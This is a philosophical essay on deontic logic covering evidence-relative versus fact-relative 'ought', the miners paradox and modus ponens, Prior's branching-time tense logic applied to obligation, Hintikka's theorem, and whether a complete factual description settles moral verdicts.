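Suppose I find a man who seems to have fainted and wonder whether I ought to shout to revive him. On what Prichard called the objective view, I have a duty to shout only if the man really has fainted and shouting would revive him. I may not know whether he has fainted, and I can't know beforehand that shouting will work. The same is true whenever we try to change something in the world. So if the objective view is right, nobody can ever know that they have a particular duty, or do it because they know it is their duty. Ross observed that we could still know moral rules, because they are hypothetical. I can know that if shouting would revive the man, I ought to shout. Ten years later, Prior separated conditional rules from categorical verdicts in much the same way.

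Prichard also described a driver coming out of a side road onto a main road. On the objective view, she has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic. So if she slows down and finds the main road empty, she ought to conclude that she was wrong to think she had to. Hardly anyone would conclude this, because we think she ought to slow down to protect anyone who might be there, even if the road turns out to be empty.

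Prichard admitted that some of our habits favour the objective view. If A thinks he ought to vote for X, and B wants to change his mind, B will argue about what X and Y would actually do in office. This suggests that A's duty depends on how the candidates would behave, not on how he expects them to behave. Prichard replied that once the argument is over, we think A's duty depends on what he now believes, whether or not B has convinced him. On Prichard's account, B was trying to put A into a state of mind in which voting for Y would *become* his duty.

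This was a change for Prichard as well as for Ross. In an earlier paper reprinted in Prichard (2002), he had held that people who don't know some of the relevant circumstances can't answer the question of what they ought to do. On his later view, their ignorance helps determine the answer.

Prichard argued that duty depends on what the agent thinks. This seems too lenient, because a driver who is convinced for no good reason that nobody uses the main road would have no duty to slow down. If duty depends on her evidence instead, she still has a duty to slow down, since she has seen main roads before and knows what they are for.

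### The miners

Prichard's driver might still defend the objective view by saying she doesn't know whether she ought to slow down but is taking no chances. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a case in which this defence fails, taken from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If the rescuers block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten live. If they block the other, all the water flows into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, each shaft half fills and one miner drowns.

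| | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Given all the facts, the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, since that saves ten, but given only their evidence, they ought to block neither. As the last column shows, blocking neither is sure to save nine, while blocking either shaft saves five on average, because it is equally likely to save ten or nobody. Kolodny and MacFarlane think most reasonable moral theories would agree, including those that do not tell people to maximise expected good.

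The rescuers know for certain that blocking neither shaft is not what they ought to do given all the facts, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would save one more life. Yet it is what they ought to do given their evidence. So what one ought to do given one's evidence is not just a best guess at what one ought to do given all the facts.

What one ought to do can differ from what would in fact be best, because the facts alone only give a ranking of the outcomes, and people choosing under uncertainty also need to know how much better or worse each outcome is. Suppose the driver would lose one unit of value by slowing down and 1,000 in a collision. If slowing down would prevent the collision, she ought to slow down whenever the probability of meeting a car is above one in a thousand. If the hazard were instead a muddy puddle, and driving through it would lose her five units, she ought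 to slow down only if the probability of meeting it was above one in five. In both cases the best outcome is to drive straight on and meet nothing. For the miners, if p is the probability that they are in A, blocking A saves 10p of them on average, while blocking neither shaft saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block A only if p is greater than 0.9.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published a medical case with the same structure in 1991. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first would relieve the complaint but not quite cure it. One of the other two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the first drug, although she knows one of the others would be better.

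The evidence-relative ought is attractive for a formal system because its verdicts don't require knowing every fact of the situation. The rescuers can derive what they ought to do from the table and the odds without knowing where the miners are. Carl's debt to Dora also becomes easier to handle, because he needs only the premise that nothing *in his evidence* outweighs his reason to pay, rather than the premise that nothing at all does. If Dora has completely hidden her plan to have her former husband beaten up, that premise is true, and Carl ought to pay her.

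### Describing the evidence

Someone still has to describe the evidence, and a person has a lot of it. Carl's evidence includes everything he has seen and can remember, perhaps even an odd remark Dora made about her former husband in March, which he may have forgotten until someone asks. A complete description of his evidence would be far shorter than a complete description of the world, but nobody could write it out either. He needs a description of the *relevant* evidence, so he still has to work out which items matter.

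The evidence must also yield at least rough probabilities. Ross reports that Prichard saw a difficulty here for his own view, because in borderline cases a person may be unable to tell whether he thinks an act is likely enough to help that it is his duty. A rescuer who thinks there is about a nine in ten chance that the miners are in A has this problem.

People can also get more evidence. Finding out where the miners are would raise the expected number saved from nine to ten, so the rescuers ought to do it if the search is expected to cause less than one death. A system for deriving evidence-relative duties would therefore need to include what the rescuers could learn, and how quickly, as well as what they already know. Otherwise it would imply that they ought to leave both shafts open even when they could locate the miners by shouting down one.

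### Advice from people who know more

Suppose a rescuer says that she ought to leave both shafts open, and a man who knows that the miners are in A replies, "No, you ought to block A." He seems to disagree with her and to be right. But if "ought" is relative to her evidence, her claim is true and his is false. Kolodny and MacFarlane consider this a strong objection to the evidence-relative view.

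Prichard's remarks about voting suggest an answer. The adviser gives the rescuer new evidence by telling her where the miners are, and this makes it her duty to block A. But that doesn't explain why he says "no", since on this account her claim was true when she made it. The answer also depends on her believing him. If she has good reason to think that he is lying, she doesn't learn from him where the miners are, and his advice remains false on the evidence-relative view. Yet it would be reasonable for him to go on believing that she ought to block A.

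One might say instead that "ought" has two senses and that the adviser is using the fact-relative one. The two speakers would then not be disagreeing, because they would mean different things by "ought". Kolodny and MacFarlane also describe a variant in which the adviser's "ought" fits neither sense. This adviser doesn't know where the miners are, but he understands how the water will behave. If the rescuers block neither shaft, a clay wall will collapse, sealing off A and flooding B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and each shaft will half fill.

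| | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 10 | 0 | 5 |

He tells the rescuer that she ought to block A. He can't mean that this is best given all the facts, because wherever the miners are, another option is better. He also can't mean that it is best given her evidence, which still favours blocking neither. We would need a third sense of "ought" to explain what he means, and further cases would require more. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts".

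Another possibility is that "ought" is relative to the combined evidence of everyone in the conversation. But the best-informed adviser may be someone nobody expected. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine physicists running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft who happen to have heard noises from A. To allow for every possible adviser, we would have to count evidence that anyone might have. The rescuers have no idea which action all that evidence would support, so they would find it almost as hard to tell what they ought to do as if "ought" were relative to all the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer the view that whether an "ought" claim is true depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. The adviser can then reject the rescuer's claim because he is judging it by his own information.

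Whichever account is right for English, the operator O from standard deontic logic lacks a parameter for information. A designer could write Oᵢ for "it is obligatory given information i". The fact-relative ought is the special case in which i contains all the facts. The designer would then have to decide whose information to use, which depends partly on what the system is for. If the system advises the rescuers and has a map of the mine that they lack, it should presumably use the map.

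### Does modus ponens fail for "ought"?

Modus ponens is the rule that from "if p, then q" and p, one may infer q. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that it fails in the miners case. The rescuers might reason like this:

- If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
- If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
- The miners are in A or in B.
- So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

All three premises seem true, but the conclusion contradicts the verdict that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. The derivation needs only modus ponens and two standard rules for "or". Kolodny and MacFarlane blame modus ponens because they can get an equally bad result without the rules for "or". The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, so it is false that they ought to block A. But if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. It follows that the miners are not in A, although the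 rescuers cannot find out where the miners are by reasoning this way.

Their explanation uses *information states*, which are sets of possibilities compatible with what we know. The rescuers' information state contains two relevant kinds of possibility, those in which the miners are in A (a) and those in which they are in B (b). The best act given {a, b} is to block neither shaft, the best given {a} is to block A, and the best given {b} is to block B. To evaluate "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", we remove the possibilities in which they aren't in A and ask what is best given the rest. Only {a} remains, and blocking A is best given {a}, so the conditional is true. If the miners are in fact in A, "the miners are in A" is also true. But the rescuers don't know this, so their information state is still {a, b}, and "we ought to block A" is false. The modus ponens inference therefore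 has true premises and a false conclusion.

Many philosophers resist giving up modus ponens. Andrić, in *The Case of the Miners*, defends the evidence-relative view by rejecting the two conditionals on the reading that leads to the paradox. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that we can solve the paradox while keeping modus ponens, and Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, argues that rejecting it is "orthogonal to the puzzle". In a later paper, *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, Charlow reports a fairly broad consensus that the challenge to modus ponens fails on the right understanding of logical consequence, but he also offers a new counterexample. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, separates Kolodny and MacFarlane's claim that "ought" is relative to a body of information from their claim that modus ponens is invalid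 for it. One can accept the first claim and still hope to save modus ponens.

Someone designing a formal system might try to avoid the problem by moving O to the front, so that the conditionals become O(in A → block A) and O(in B → block B). This doesn't help in standard deontic logic. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that deontic logicians usually take the ideal possibilities to be among those that might be actual. Since the rescuers know that the miners are in one of the shafts, we also have O(in A ∨ in B). These three formulas together entail O(block A ∨ block B), which is again incompatible with blocking neither.

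A two-place operator does better. If we write O(q | p) for "q is obligatory given p", then O(block A | in A) and O(block B | in B) do not together imply that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that speakers of every known language express conditional duties by combining a word for "if" with a word for "ought", which would be a remarkable coincidence if the combination were an idiom. That is a good objection to a theory of English, but the designer of a formal system can choose any notation that works. Their other objection, which also affects designers, is that some sentences mix duties with ordinary facts, such as "if John has promised to give up smoking, then either he ought to give it up or he will be released from his promise". A system that handles them needs an ordinary "if" as well as the two-place operator.

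Even if Kolodny and MacFarlane are right, their argument affects only some uses of modus ponens. They don't question it for the truth-functional conditional of textbook logic, and they show that it is safe for the English "if" whenever the reasoner knows the "if" part to be true. In that case every possibility in the information state already fits the "if" part, so supposing it removes none. Carl knows that his debt falls due today, so he can safely apply a rule about debts that fall due. The risk comes from applying such rules to suppositions. A program that applied its rules only to recorded facts would leave both shafts open. If it also reasoned by cases, it might conclude that the rescuers ought to block one.

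## Can a description of the situation include what will happen next?

The trapped miners are in one shaft or the other, and someone with a map or good hearing could find out which. Other things that matter to a choice may be impossible to find out because they haven't happened yet. Under the repaired rule about debts, Carl must pay unless Dora will use the money to hurt someone, which depends on the future. Carl has learned what Dora intends, but her intention is a present state of mind and could change.

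### Prior's objection to "total consequences"

Some early twentieth-century philosophers defined a right act as the one with the best consequences. Broad (1914), in *Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics*, pointed out that G. E. Moore's definition mentions only consequences, so a person's motive makes no difference to whether the act is right. On such a definition, a description of the situation has to include everything each possible act would lead to.

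Prior objected to this in "The Consequences of Actions" (1956), reprinted in his *Papers on Time and Tense*. As Gerdes and Øhrstrøm report his argument, we can't define obligation by "the best total consequences" because the notion of total consequences doesn't make sense. The future depends on choices that free agents haven't made yet.

Suppose it is the evening before Carl's debt to Dora is due. Tomorrow he will either pay her or keep the money. The day after, she will either have her former husband beaten up or drop the plan. If Carl keeps the money, she could still borrow some from someone else. Suppose also that paying the debt has a value of 4 and the attack has a value of −100.

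| Tomorrow | The day after | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Carl pays | Dora has him beaten up | −96 |
| Carl pays | Dora drops the plan | 4 |
| Carl keeps the money | Dora has him beaten up | −100 |
| Carl keeps the money | Dora drops the plan | 0 |

Dora's choice determines whether paying leads to −96 or 4. If she is free and hasn't decided, there is no fact this evening about which outcome will follow, and so there is no such thing as the total consequences of paying.

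This problem is more serious than the difficulty of foreseeing consequences, which better information could reduce. Even someone who knew every thought in Dora's head and every course that events might take could not know which course they will take, because there is not yet a fact about it. If Prior was right, there is a complete description of the present, and perhaps a complete catalogue of possible futures, but no complete description of what will happen.

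Prior may not have seen this difficulty when he wrote about complete knowledge in 1949. According to a chapter by Øhrstrøm in *The Metaphysics of Time* (Hasle, Jakobsen and Øhrstrøm, 2020), Prior rejected free will at sixteen and gave up determinism for good only in 1954, after periods of doubt. A determinist would hold that complete knowledge of the present and the laws of nature is enough to infer the future.

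The objection affects some duties much more than others. On Ross's list, the duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs and show gratitude rest on what has already happened. Carl borrowed the money, and nothing Dora does next week can change that. The duties to help people and not injure them depend on how things turn out. An open future is therefore a problem mainly for theories that make all duties depend on results, and for the exceptions that other theories make because of results.

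### Three replies

Someone who wants to define right acts by their results can use *expected* consequences instead of actual ones. Moore considered a view of this kind, and restated it in *Free Will*, a chapter of his book *Ethics*. On this view, an act is right whenever its foreseeable consequences are likely to be the best possible, even if the actual ones aren't. If a is the chance of an attack when Carl pays, and b is the chance when he keeps the money, the two acts have these expected values:

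- Paying: 4 − 100a
- Keeping the money: −100b

Paying is better exactly when it raises the chance of an attack by less than four percentage points (a − b < 0.04). If a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, paying comes to −46 and keeping the money to −10, so Carl ought to keep it. The calculation doesn't require a fact about what Dora will do.

The reply requires probabilities for the agent's free choices. If those choices have objective chances, the chances belong in a complete description of the present. Otherwise, the probabilities can only reflect someone's evidence, and the duty is relative to that evidence. Either way, the reply abandons the definition Prior attacked, and his argument seems to have no force against the new one.

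Determinists can keep the old definition, because if the present and the laws of nature fix everything that follows, Dora's decision is already fixed too. But a comparison of Carl's two acts must also cover the act he won't perform, which has no actual consequences. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, therefore restates the theory to say that a right act is one that *would* have the best consequences if someone performed it. A determinist can imagine the present changed just enough for Carl to perform the other act, and ask what would then follow under the laws.

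Prior's earlier work contains arguments on both sides of this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1953 he quoted Aristotle's argument that nobody would need to deliberate if the future were already determined. But in a typescript from around 1941 he had held that people are causes within the causal chain. That seems a good answer to Aristotle, since Carl's deliberation can affect what he does even if earlier events made him deliberate as he did. Prior also thought then that a determined world might be "loosely packed", like coarse powder in a box, where grains can move in one corner without disturbing those in another. In such a world Carl's payment would have definite consequences, and he wouldn't have to trace them through the rest of history. But this reply assumes determinism, which may be false.

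On the remaining reply, Dora is free, but there is still a truth about what she will do. If she drops the plan on the day, anyone who said beforehand "she'll drop it" was right, although she could have made them wrong. Someone with a God's-eye view could then know what she will do. Prior disagreed. As Hasle and colleagues summarise his view, presentism, roughly the doctrine that only the present exists, gives obvious grounds for denying that God foreknows undetermined events. In the same volume, David Hunt argues that presentism doesn't give such grounds, but he agrees with Prior that it is reasonable to doubt whether there are truths about undetermined events.

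Even if there are such truths, they aren't enough to show which act is better, because the true future contains only one of Carl's two acts. Suppose he will keep the money and Dora will drop the plan. To know whether he chose the better act, we also need to know what she would freely have done if he had paid. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows truths of this kind too, but it is hard to say what would make them true, since Dora never makes that choice. Of the three replies, the appeal to expected consequences assumes the least about the world.

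### Branching time

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think that moral reasoning presupposes free choice, meaning that more than one future is open to the person choosing. They think a robot could reason about morality without being free in this way, but it would need a representation of what it is to act freely. They take this representation from Prior's tense logic.

The logic treats tenses as operators on sentences. If p is a sentence, Fp means "it will be the case that p" and Pp means "it has been the case that p". (P here does not mean "permitted", so permission is written ¬O¬.) A number in brackets adds a duration, so F(1)p means "tomorrow, p" and P(1)p means "yesterday, p". A sentence such as "Carl is in debt" counts as complete without a date, and can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Prior took this idea from ancient and medieval logicians, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

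Two more operators are M, for "it is possible that", and N, for "it is necessary that", where Np means ¬M¬p. Time has the shape of a tree. Each moment has one past but may have several futures, because we can't undo what has happened but some of what comes next is still up to us. A *chronicle*, or possible course of time, is a single path through the tree, from the past through the present and along one branch.

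A sentence is true or false at a moment on a chronicle. The rules are:

- F(n)p is true at a moment on a chronicle if p is true n days later on that chronicle.
- P(n)p is true if p was true n days earlier.
- Mp is true if p is true on at least one chronicle that runs through the moment.
- Np is true if p is true on every chronicle that runs through it.

In Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's example, an agent in a situation S0 faces two possible situations for tomorrow, S1 and S2, and four chronicles, c10, c11, c20 and c21. They leave the situations abstract, but Carl's case fits. Let S0 be this evening, S1 the situation where Carl pays and S2 the one where he keeps the money. Let s1 and s2 describe S1 and S2, and let h be "Dora has her former husband beaten up". The chronicles then follow the order of the earlier table, and at S0 the sentences have these values:

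| Sentence | c10 | c11 | c20 | c21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(1)s1: Carl will pay tomorrow | true | true | false | false |
| F(2)h: the attack will happen the day after | true | false | true | false |
| MF(2)h: the attack may happen | true | true | true | true |
| NF(2)h: the attack is bound to happen | false | false | false | false |

Both MF(1)s1 and MF(1)s2 are true, because Carl can do either. Neither NF(1)s1 nor NF(1)s2 is true, because he doesn't have to do either one in particular. But he has to do one of them, so N(F(1)s1 ∨ F(1)s2) is true. The diagram also illustrates Prior's objection to the old definition of a right act, which requires a single chronicle. When Carl pays, he rules out c20 and c21 but doesn't choose between c10 and c11, so his act leaves a set of chronicles.

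Logicians disagree about how to read "it will be". The rules above give the *Ockhamist* reading, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. On this reading, "Dora will have him beaten up" is true on some chronicles and false on others, and "either she will or she won't", F(2)h ∨ F(2)¬h, is true on all of them. On the *Peircean* reading, named after the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, "it will be" means "it is bound to be", so F(2)h means what the Ockhamist writes as NF(2)h. Then "she will" and "she won't" are both false this evening, and so is "either she will or she won't".

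Prior preferred the Peircean reading. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm chose the Ockhamist one because it is closer to everyday reasoning, and they have a point. If Dora drops the plan, a friend who had said "she won't do it" will feel entitled to say "I told you so", even though his prediction was false on the Peircean reading. But we can't say whether an Ockhamist prediction is true this evening without picking a chronicle. Jacek Wawer's chapter, which Hasle and colleagues summarise, proves that truth relative to a chronicle is equivalent to truth relative to a doomsday at its end, provided that the end of time is also in a sense beyond time. Judging an Ockhamist "will" is therefore something like looking back from the end of time to see whether the event happened.

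Cresswell's *The Prior Future* (2007) gives some of Prior's logics of undetermined time a standard semantics built from times and possible worlds, as an alternative to branching.

The choice of reading affects the debt rule's exception for creditors who will use the money to hurt someone. On the Peircean reading, ¬F(2)h is true this evening because the attack isn't bound to happen. If the other conditions hold, a system with this clause would imply that Carl has a duty to pay, even if the attack were nearly certain. With F(2)¬h instead, the system would not imply a duty to pay until the attack had become impossible. On the Ockhamist reading, the two clauses are equivalent, but both are true on two chronicles and false on the other two. Carl would do better with an exception about what Dora now intends, or about how likely she is to carry it out.

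### Adding obligation

To reason about duties, the system also needs the operator O. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm don't fix its meaning. A simple definition, useful for testing principles, is that Op is true at a moment if p is true on all the best chronicles still open at that moment.

The *Kantian principle* relates obligation to possibility:

OF(x)p → MF(x)p

If it ought to be that p will be the case in x days, then it is possible that p will be the case in x days. This follows from the definition, since the best open chronicles are open ones (assuming there are some best ones). Suppose Carl has exactly two hundred pounds this evening and loses it all in a casino overnight. If he cannot raise more tomorrow, no open chronicle includes his paying Dora then. So by morning he has no actual duty to pay her that day.

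This does not let people escape their debts by gambling, because the tenses distinguish what Carl ought to do now from what he ought to do later. This evening OF(1)s1 may well be true, and Carl violates that obligation by going to the casino. In the morning he has other duties, such as telling Dora and offering to pay in instalments.

The principle is also weaker than "ought implies can". If Carl wakes up with no money but has a lottery ticket that could win at noon, there is an open chronicle on which he pays. So MF(1)s1 is true, and the principle doesn't excuse him even though paying is hardly within his power.

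The Kantian principle has an unwelcome result if only what actually happens is possible. The ancient Greek logician Diodorus held this view, and his "Master Argument" for it occupied Prior for much of his career. Applied to Carl, it goes like this:

1. Suppose Carl isn't paying and never will.
2. Then it was true in the past that he would never pay.
3. What was true in the past can't now be otherwise.
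4. But if he did pay, it would always have been true that he would.
5. So it is impossible for him to pay.

By the Kantian principle, Carl then has no duty to pay. The same reasoning applies to everyone who fails to do something, so nobody ever neglects a duty.

In his first paper on tense logic, Prior rejected the step from "he isn't paying and never will" to "it was true that he never would", because it can fail when the matter was undetermined. The Peircean reading lets us deny instead that whatever happens was always going to happen. An Ockhamist can say that "it was true that he would never pay" is about the future, despite its past tense, and so isn't fixed as the past is. Each of these answers leaves Carl able to do what he doesn't do, and he can't neglect a duty without that ability.

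### The impossible and the forbidden

The *Hintikka principle* goes in the other direction, from impossibility to prohibition:

¬MF(x)p → O¬F(x)p

According to the Hintikka principle, if it is impossible that p will be the case, then p is forbidden. This also follows from the definition of O, because what happens on no open chronicle happens on none of the best ones. But suppose the only bridge is down and Anna can't reach Ben's house by noon tomorrow. The Kantian principle sensibly implies that she has no duty to be there by noon, but the Hintikka principle implies that she is forbidden to be, which sounds wrong. Øhrstrøm and colleagues ask, "why should what is impossible also be forbidden?"

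The principle also makes whatever is inevitable obligatory. Substituting ¬p for p gives ¬MF(x)¬p → O¬F(x)¬p, which on the Ockhamist reading is equivalent to NF(x)p → OF(x)p. If Dora's hired men are already on their way and nobody can stop them, then it ought to be that they beat up her former husband. This odd result follows from the definition of O, because the attack happens on every chronicle still open and therefore on the best of them. OF(x)p means only that the best we can now hope for includes p, and doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to bring p about.

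Anne Kathrine Kjær, Jörg Zeller and Peter Øhrstrøm edited Prior's posthumous paper *The logic of obligation and the obligations of the logician* for *Synthese* in 2012. The undated manuscript is in the Bodleian Library in Oxford. The Hintikka principle is a tensed form of the theorem Prior defended in the paper. His defence rests on a reasonable assumption that Øhrstrøm and colleagues call Hintikka's rule.

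A reasonable assumption can imply that impossible acts are forbidden. Most people would agree that if Carl can't do one thing without doing something forbidden, then the first thing is forbidden too. Suppose theft is forbidden. Carl isn't in two towns at once on any open chronicle, and propositional logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if Carl is in two towns at once, he steals" is true on every open chronicle. Carl therefore can't be in two towns at once without stealing, so being in two towns at once is forbidden. This odd result comes from the logician's "if", and it seems harmless because nobody can break such a prohibition.

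Miguel López-Astorga's *What Is Possible and What Is Permitted* (2017) reviews psychological reasons why people may reject the theorem despite Prior's proof. His *Hintikka's Theorem Does Not Hold in Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2024) argues that the theorem fails in a logic designed for a computer program that always works with insufficient knowledge. This logic scores a statement by the evidence for it, using the formula (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k), where w is the total evidence, w⁺ is the favourable part and k is a constant, usually 1.

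López-Astorga compares "the impossible is forbidden" with "the possible is forbidden". Most of the forbidden acts we come across are possible, so the second statement gets more favourable evidence. If each statement had ten items of evidence, with one favourable to the first and nine favourable to the second, their scores would be about 0.14 and 0.86. If asked what is forbidden, the program would answer "the possible". This probably explains why the theorem sounds wrong, since people don't bother to prohibit what can't be done. But it doesn't refute Prior, whose claim was about what follows from a rule, not about which prohibitions people meet.

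A deontic system can keep the Kantian principle without the Hintikka principle. Let O\*p mean that p is obligatory in the earlier sense and could fail to be the case, that is, Op ∧ M¬p. Then nothing impossible is forbidden and nothing inevitable is obligatory, but whatever is obligatory is possible. Standard deontic logic can't keep the Hintikka principle without the Kantian one. The Hintikka principle implies that whatever is permitted is possible, and by the axiom Op → ¬O¬p whatever is obligatory is permitted, so whatever is obligatory is possible. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm regard it as an open question which such principles a system should accept.

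### Evaluating the possible futures

The tree and the rules for P, F, M and N don't determine which chronicles are better. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm say that the system needs a procedure for evaluating chronicles. They propose defining O by a set of rules and evaluative principles suited to the context, but they don't supply such a set.

A ranking of the chronicles wouldn't be enough either, because we can agree on the tree and on the value of every chronicle in it and still disagree about what Carl ought to do. The best chronicle in his case is c11, where he pays and Dora drops the plan, so by the simple definition of O he ought to pay. But he reaches c11 only if Dora drops the plan, and she may not. If we judge each act by its worst result instead, paying is still better, at −96 against −100. Paying is also better by 4 if we hold Dora's decision fixed, whatever it is. Yet with the probabilities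 used earlier, the expected value of keeping the money is 36 higher, because paying makes the attack more likely.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe a disagreement like this from the film *I, Robot* (2004). After a car accident, a robot finds Detective Spooner and a twelve-year-old girl drowning in a river, calculates that Spooner has the better chance of survival, and saves him. Spooner doesn't dispute the odds, but he thinks that a human being would have tried to save the girl, and that somebody should have, even though her chance was poor.

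## With a complete description, would the verdict follow automatically?

Suppose Carl has a complete description of his situation. It gives the sum, the date, his bank balance, Dora's intentions, the weather in Lisbon and everything else. If the future is open, it gives the possible futures and their chances. Does it follow that he ought to pay her, or that he ought not to?

The verdict follows trivially if "every fact" includes moral facts. The list would then include either "Carl ought to pay Dora today" or its denial, so reaching the verdict would only require copying it out. Here, a complete description therefore means one that contains every fact except moral ones.

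### Four answers in Prior's book

Prior gave one answer in his passage on debts and quoted three others a few pages later. David Hume thought that once we know every circumstance of a case, the understanding has nothing left to do. The approval or blame that follows is a feeling, the work of "the heart". On this view, Carl's verdict is a feeling he has in response to the complete description, not a conclusion he infers from it.

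Thomas Reid, Hume's Scottish critic, replied that a man who knows all the facts and is still deliberating "has a point to determine", namely whether he ought to do the act. Presumably he can get this judgement wrong.

Prichard argued in a 1912 article that duties seem to need proof only because we describe acts incompletely. If a woman describes her intended act as giving X a present, it is reasonable to ask why she should do it, but if she describes it as repaying X with a present, Prichard thought she needs no further reason because the obligation is self-evident. His "complete" statement of the act adds only one relevant fact, which is far less than a complete description of the world.

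Prior thought the verdict follows from the description together with a moral rule. He noted that Hume, Reid and Prichard all agreed that nobody can infer the verdict from the other facts alone. His view is consistent with this because his inference also uses the rule as a premise. Whichever of the four was right, a formal system needs something that isn't in the description, which might be a record of what people approve of, a judgement someone has already made, a self-evident duty or a rule.

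### Why facts alone yield no "ought"

The definition of validity explains why the second premise is necessary. A million facts about Carl, none of which contains the word "ought", do not validly imply "Carl ought to pay". If we reinterpret "ought to pay" so that it applies to nobody, the premises stay true, because they don't contain the phrase, but the conclusion becomes false. Adding another million facts of the same sort would make no difference.

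When Prior defended this thesis in 1949, he took one of his examples from the economist J. N. Keynes. Economists have to find out what free competition leads to before anyone can say how close it comes to an ideal economy, but no amount of such knowledge will establish what the ideal is.

In 1960 Prior changed his mind and published counterexamples. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, discusses three of them:

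- Tea-drinking is common in England. So either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- No man is over twenty feet high. So no man over twenty feet high ought to sit in an ordinary chair.
- Undertakers are church officers. So undertakers ought to be reverent if church officers ought to be.

All three inferences are valid. If the conclusion about New Zealanders isn't really a moral one, we can use it as a non-moral premise, add the non-moral premise "tea-drinking is not common in England", and infer that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral conclusion. So whether or not the first conclusion is moral, a moral conclusion seems to follow from non-moral premises.

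Pigden thinks that the examples require only a small repair to the thesis. The first inference is still valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" or with "ought *not* to be shot". He calls an expression vacuous in the conclusion of an inference if we can replace it with any other expression of the same grammatical type without making the inference invalid. One can then prove that any non-logical expression that occurs non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid inference also occurs in the premises. This holds for "ought" just as it does for "hedgehog". The argument that uses the tea-drinking sentence as a premise is no exception, because "ought" already occurs in that premise.

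"This debt falls due today" entails "if people ought to pay every debt on the day it falls due, Carl ought to pay this one today", by the same form of inference as in the undertaker example. This is Prior's debt syllogism with the rule moved from the premises into the conclusion. So a complete description without any rules gives Carl conditional verdicts, one for every rule that anybody could propose. If today is Tuesday, the description also entails "if nobody ought to pay debts on a Tuesday, Carl ought not to pay today". To reach an unconditional verdict, he has to know which rules are true.

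In his proof, Pigden treats "ought" as an ordinary expression whose meaning we may vary. Gerhard Schurz, whom he is answering, treats it as an operator with a logic of its own, like O in standard deontic logic. If we hold the meaning of O fixed, a few obligations follow from any facts, such as the obligation that Carl either pay or not pay. But Carl can't violate that obligation, so it doesn't help him decide whether to pay.

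The thesis also concerns logic, not meaning. In pure logic "Fritz is a bachelor" doesn't entail "Fritz has no wife", because we may reinterpret "bachelor", but most people would say the definition of the word connects the two. A definition might connect facts with duties in the same way. Pigden argues that Hume himself accepted such a definition, in which a virtue is any mental quality that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. If Hume was right, a complete description that included the reactions of suitable spectators would settle which qualities are virtues. But the designer of a formal system would have to add the definition as a premise, and people disagree about such definitions at least as much as about moral rules.

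### The table of cases

Carl therefore needs true rules as well as facts. One argument seems to guarantee that there are some. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, directed it against particularism, the view that what is right doesn't depend on a suitable supply of general moral principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows:

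1. Worlds that are alike in all natural facts are alike morally.
2. So if N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on are the complete natural descriptions that go with right acts, any act that fits one of them is right. In symbols, ∀x(Nx → Mx), where N means "N₁ or N₂ or N₃ …" and M means "is right".
3. The descriptions N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on have something in common.
4. A true conditional of this form, whose descriptions have something in common, is a moral principle.
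5. So there are true moral principles.

The first step is the supervenience of moral facts on natural ones. Together with the second, it already gives us a table with every possible complete description on the left and a verdict on the right. If a situation had only thirty yes-or-no facts, the table would have more than a billion rows. With three hundred, it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But as long as there are moral verdicts at all, the table exists in the same sense as any mathematical function.

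With the table and a complete description, Carl could find his row and read off the verdict. So Prior was right that complete knowledge would let us infer our obligations automatically, even if he meant knowledge that leaves nothing out.

Nobody could use the table. Carl would need the whole description to find his row. The row would also fit only his situation, since any other would differ in some respect, so nobody could have learned its verdict from an earlier case. Someone would have to judge Carl's case to fill in the row, and he wanted the table so that he wouldn't have to do that.

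The table also would not explain why any act is right, because each row includes all the irrelevant facts as well. Väyrynen distinguishes two jobs that people have wanted principles to do, and the table can do neither. Principles serve as standards when they explain why acts are right or wrong, and as guides when they help conscientious people act well more reliably than they otherwise would.

Prior described a single row of this table in 1949, when he conceded that we may have no more helpful rule than that any situation exactly like this one would create the same obligation. Supervenience guarantees that some rule of this form is true, whatever the obligation turns out to be. People with opposed moral views can therefore both accept that there is such a rule.

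A formal system must be much shorter than the table. Morality is *codifiable* if it can be stated in a finite set of rules that people or machines can apply without further moral judgement. Even a table with a column for every fact in the world can have a very short summary. Anna's duty to return the car depended on three facts, so its table can be summarised as "she promised, Ben made no threat and the neighbour is well".

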